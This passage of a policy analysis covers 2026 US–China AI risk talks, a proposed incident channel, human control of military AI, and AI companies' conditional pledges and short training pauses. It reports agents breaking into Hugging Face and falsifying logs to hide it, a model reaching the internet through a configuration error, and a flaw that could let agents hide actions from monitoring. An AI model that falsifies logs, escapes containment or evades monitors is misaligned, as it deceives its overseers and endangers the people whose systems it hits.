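The two versions of the dialogue are so similar that officials probably agreed on the wording in advance and let each government choose its own term for the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Neither version mentions slowing or limiting AI.

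The lists differ more on nuclear weapons. According to a copy of the American fact sheet in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), Trump advocated arms control negotiations between the United States, Russia and China. The Chinese list leaves this out but says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. China was apparently more willing to discuss accidents and misunderstandings than limits on its weapons.

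Both governments also promised a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In May the White House had promised only "fairness and reciprocity" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi says that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". He was talking about the whole relationship rather than AI, but this is hard to reconcile with what Bessent said about the AI race two months later: "We must stay ahead." The two governments can avoid that disagreement while they only exchange views, but they would have to address it if they negotiated limits, because any limit would either preserve the American lead or let China narrow it.

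Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. An American official would probably hear that as a request to relax export controls.

### How an incident channel might work

Neither government has said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its big AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need some technical staff to handle the reports.

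Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent built by an American company escaped from a test and shut down a hospital in Shanghai, Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American servers and have to decide whether it was deliberate. Beijing would be less likely to retaliate if American officials had already called to say that it was an accident and to explain how to stop the agent. Such accidents are now plausible. In July 2026, almost 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

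Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

A government that made such a call would be admitting that one of its companies had lost control of an agent, and it might reveal what the agent could do. Triolo therefore thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. But because these admissions would be embarrassing, they could also be credible signals. A government that promptly reported accidents it could have hidden, as Soviet officials hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, would give its rival some evidence that it was honest, though not that it was willing to stop building more capable AI.

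### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange would help prepare for Amodei's second step, agreed testing before release.

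On 16 November the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

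Beijing has not confirmed this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua does not mention military decisions and attributes no remarks on AI to Trump. Xi's phrase had already appeared in the document he published in October 2023. Centrum.cz points out in its Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese Foreign Ministry named no specific limits on military systems either.

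China does not seem to have contradicted Bessent, and Xi's phrase is broad enough to include armies. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Both governments put the nuclear understanding reached in Lima in writing. The Shenzhen agreement covers far more weapons, but the evidence for it is an American official's account of a conversation.

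Bessent's wording also leaves open a question raised by Centrum.cz: whether it would be enough for a person to approve a whole operation, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. For example, a general could order 500 drones to attack anything in a valley that looks like a tank for the next six hours. The drones would choose all the targets, but either government could probably claim that this complied because a human gave the order. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

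The US and Chinese armed forces both have reasons to use more autonomous weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies. On 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of military AI and drones. Liao still favours clear limits on what machines may decide, because commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

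An American law would be a stronger commitment than a statement in an interview. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability as the military adopts AI, but that Congress has not passed them.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met. The Chinese list had included a promised exchange in November, and Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua nor VOA mentions a session in its account of the meeting. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new US–China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If AI officials met, their governments seem not to have announced it. The governments might also have counted the presidents'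 conversation as the promised exchange.

### What each government has said about slowing down

In September, the day after Xi left, Trump ruled out slowing down, saying the United States would not be putting on "brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). He did not say he would slow down if China did, or name any other condition. Chinese officials had good reason to believe him, because his government was encouraging companies to build more data centres. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, added that the United States would reject any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control".

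When American AI companies called for a slowdown, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman called the debate "fear-mongering" and did not name any condition under which China would slow down. He could have said that China would consider it if the United States, which leads in AI, went first. China would have given up nothing by saying so, and it would have put pressure on Washington. But the appeals came from companies, so China was not turning down an offer from the American government.

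Xi himself has been more consistent and more polite, but vague. The model in *Costly Concealment* showed that keeping up a cooperative message can reassure a rival, but "human control" is a poor message for this. A government can claim that almost any AI project is under human control, so one that was racing would have very little to hide.

By November Trump had softened. KJZZ reported that at a press conference on the 20th he said of superintelligence that the "problem is, it may be too super", and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He also told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Because the guardrails would be joint, these remarks come close to making American limits conditional on Chinese ones. But Trump named no specific limit, so nobody could later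 check whether he had kept his word.

Trump also gave up little by making the remarks. He did not offer to close a data centre or delay a model, and at the same press conference he urged communities to welcome data centres and said he wouldn't let American companies build them abroad. Guardrails may also have been popular. Voters from both parties had just shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres, and a series of technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. A president who had no intention of limiting AI could have said the same things for domestic reasons.

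Trump also told reporters that America was leading and China was second, and that "whoever wins SI wins". Chinese officials may have paid more attention to this than to the guardrails. A leader who fears coming second needs more assurance that his rival will also pause.

China has not publicly answered the remark about guardrails with a proposal of its own. Xinhua published its account of the Shenzhen meeting the day before Trump's press conference, so the fact that it omitted guardrails was not a refusal. The Chinese experts quoted in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, wanted other things. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization called on the United States to deal with the problems its new chip rules had caused, and Wu Xinbo of Fudan University wanted officials to carry out what the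 leaders had already agreed.

### Talks without an offer to limit AI

The two governments agreed to talk about risks although neither president had offered to limit AI development, and Trump rejected such limits a day after Xi's visit ended. Leaders can therefore start talks about risks without first signalling openness to a treaty. But the strong form of the precondition claim concerns negotiations over limits, which have not begun, so events so far are consistent with it but don't confirm it.

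Trump mentioned joint guardrails only after both governments had become alarmed by Mythos and then agreed to talk. This resembles the scenario that MIRI's team sketched, in which leaders begin with hotlines and promises about cyberattacks and turn to limits later. If the pattern continues, talks on risks may lead to openness to limits, instead of requiring it first. But the evidence is one remark at a press conference, and domestic politics could explain it just as well.

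The 2024 Geneva talks got nowhere even though both presidents had authorised them, whereas in 2026 officials agreed on a channel within months. The difference was that both governments had since seen an AI model, Mythos, that frightened them; neither president had become noticeably more willing to accept limits. This supports Chatham House's argument that progress may have to wait for a crisis, although Mythos has so far led only to an agreement to exchange views and set up an emergency channel.

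### How much more the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States has an advantage in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A limit is therefore unattractive to both, because it would end a race that the United States is winning and China thinks it could still win. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

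Past negotiations give Americans another reason for caution, according to the Los Angeles Times. In talks on joining the World Trade Organization, and later in talks with the Obama administration on cybersecurity, China said it was behind and obtained concessions. Many in Washington now believe those agreements put American companies at a disadvantage. An American president who proposed AI limits would face critics who expected the same result.

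Other analysts are more hopeful about small steps. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal for now is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for further cooperation. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, suggests starting with something easier, like farm trade, to build trust.

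Chen's suggestion is close to Osgood's advice to vary the steps and keep them small. But trust in one field may not carry over to another. Gorbachev was open about nuclear tests but not about germ weapons. Similarly, if China buys the soybeans it promised to buy, American officials may learn little about whether it would keep a promise about AI. Each government would learn more about how the other handles AI if they exchanged testing methods or reported accidents.

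McGuire is probably right about the next few months. He spoke before Trump mentioned joint guardrails, but Trump has not said what they would restrict. Such forecasts are less reliable over a longer period. In May, Mehta saw almost no support in Washington for formal talks on AI governance, but by the end of September the administration had at least agreed to a formal dialogue on AI's risks. Another incident as alarming as Mythos could also make limits easier to discuss.

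Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. The United States, which is hosting, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any guardrails would have to come from the two presidents. In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could specify the guardrails. But the presidents will have to divide their attention between AI and trade, because the truce in their tariff war expires on 10 January 2027.

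## AI companies that say they would slow down if others did

The heads of several American AI companies said in 2026 that they wanted to slow the development of frontier AI, which neither Trump nor Xi has offered to do. Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, also stopped parts of their work for a few weeks. Most of what the companies have offered still depends on others doing the same, because a company that slows down alone could lose customers and researchers to its rivals.

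### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up with its AI. The quoted commitment had no exception for close competition with other developers.

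In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separated the steps Anthropic planned to take regardless of its competitors from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic said it could not commit to the industry-wide steps on its own. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

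The new policy still promises delays, but only in certain situations and only for "highly capable" models, which roughly means AI that could replace all of Anthropic's own researchers and engineers, or that has dramatically sped up AI progress. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises that if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them.

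Neither promise covers a company in a close race with one careless rival. Anthropic may well be in that position when it matters, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the promises don't cover, and it confirmed in an April 2026 update that it remains free to do so, but it has not promised to.

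Anthropic had reasons for the change besides competition. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports the company's argument that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. An employee who pushed for the change writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A LessWrong commenter replied that if the promise had depended on other companies all along, the policy could have said so directly.

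The new version is probably a more accurate description of what Anthropic would do. But Anthropic dropped the firm promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up, which is a bad sign for anyone hoping that a public pledge will bind a company.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Simon Willison, a software developer, later reported 1,324.

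The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They signed as individuals, as the newsletter The AI Daily Brief points out, so their signatures did not commit their employers. OpenAI came closest to endorsing the letter as a company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

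The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it. An ambitious company could easily accept this request, but it was still useful, because tools for checking a slowdown take time to build and no company can build all of them alone.

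### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, without halting training. He proposed three steps, separate from his three stages of agreement between Washington and Beijing. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

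Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But he later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would halt only the release of models.

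Only the first step was an outright promise:

| Step | Does it depend on others? | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators | No | Evaluators have begun work |
| OpenAI admits outside evaluators | No, but Altman promised it after Amodei did | Evaluators have some access |
| Companies in democracies limit the rate of progress | Yes, and some forms need government support | A voluntary White House accord, which encourages outside evaluation |
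| Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate | Yes | A US–China dialogue on risks |

Even the first step is incomplete. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Governments would have the same difficulty with inspectors.

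Outside evaluators can still be useful with limited access. In October the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had not confirmed the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

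### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

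The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic's delay is longer but narrower. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had voluntarily moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continue, according to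 Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

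Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to become dangerously capable once it starts improving itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, whereas waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

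### Whether rivals matched the pauses or gained from them

No other company seems to have announced a matching pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan website Freedom Bunker. These releases show that Anthropic and Google carried on, but not that anyone gained from a pause, because companies train their models well before they release them.

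Any gain would appear only in later models and might be too small to notice. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that a "six-week delay is very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and made no progress for six weeks, it would lose almost half of that lead to a rival that kept its pace. Anthropic is still doing research, so it will probably lose less. The pauses suggest that a leading company can survive a few weeks of restraint, but they are poor evidence about whether it could survive a year-long halt.

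Rivals also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date. The blogger nevertheless believes there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law gives a company's promise some of the credibility that a government's usually lacks. Evaluators with good access could provide even better evidence.

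### How companies differ from states

Like states, companies want to know what their rivals will do before pausing, but they have more rivals. Suppose Anthropic were 90 percent sure that each of four American competitors would pause. If their decisions were independent, it would be only about 66 percent sure that all four would.

Falling behind is usually less dangerous for a company than for a country. The company may go bankrupt, but its owners and employees need not fear conquest. It might also gain from restraint. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices after recruits cited them as the reason for turning the rivals down. A government seems less likely to win over its rival's scientists and generals this way.

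However, American antitrust law makes it harder for companies to agree. It limits agreements between competitors because firms that jointly produce less can raise prices. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A joint pause would restrict output on purpose, so the companies would have to argue that the gain in safety justified it.

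A company can generally decide on its own to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The antitrust risk grows when it says "we will stop if you do" and a rival accepts, although that kind of conditional commitment might end the race. Uncertainty about antitrust law may already be discouraging milder cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* observes that American companies are not working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, even though they would all benefit from doing so.

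Congress could remove this obstacle by permitting companies to agree on limits, or make an agreement unnecessary by imposing the same limits on all of them. Amodei wants a law that would let the authorities block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company that wanted to race would then have to obey or move abroad. No government has such authority over the United States and China, so they would need a treaty and some way to enforce it themselves.

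National law would also not remove the fear of China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. Such restrictions may give China less reason to join.

### Whether company support helps a leader

A president who said she would accept limits on AI could point out that the people building it had asked for help in slowing down. That would weaken the objection that she was sacrificing American industry, and could make her promise more believable abroad. In the earlier example, a leader who was 80 percent sure that the other country's companies would obey their government was only about 58 percent sure that a pause would happen. If the companies' support raised her confidence in their obedience to 95 percent, her confidence in a pause would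 rise to about 68 percent.

Company support did not persuade Trump in September, when he ruled out slowing down. He spoke of joint guardrails in November, after the companies' appeals, but he had other reasons to do so.

Many people also doubt that the companies mean what they say. In September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. A slowdown could help it keep its position, and a reputation for caution might attract investors. The Tech Trenches blogger had dismissed an earlier Anthropic offer, which applied only if every rival joined, as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

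It is reasonable to suspect that companies offering to slow down if others do are insincere, but a conditional offer is not evidence of bad faith. A sincere company that feared falling behind would make the same offer as an insincere one that expected its rivals to refuse. Steps a company takes without waiting for its rivals, such as admitting evaluators or delaying a training run, are better evidence. These steps have real drawbacks for the company, though perhaps not enough to deter an insincere one that valued the publicity.

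A president could learn more by asking the companies to support a specific law that would limit them too. Amodei has already outlined one, but he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Unless he and other company heads answer that question, a president can say that they support slowing the race, but not that they support a treaty to stop it.
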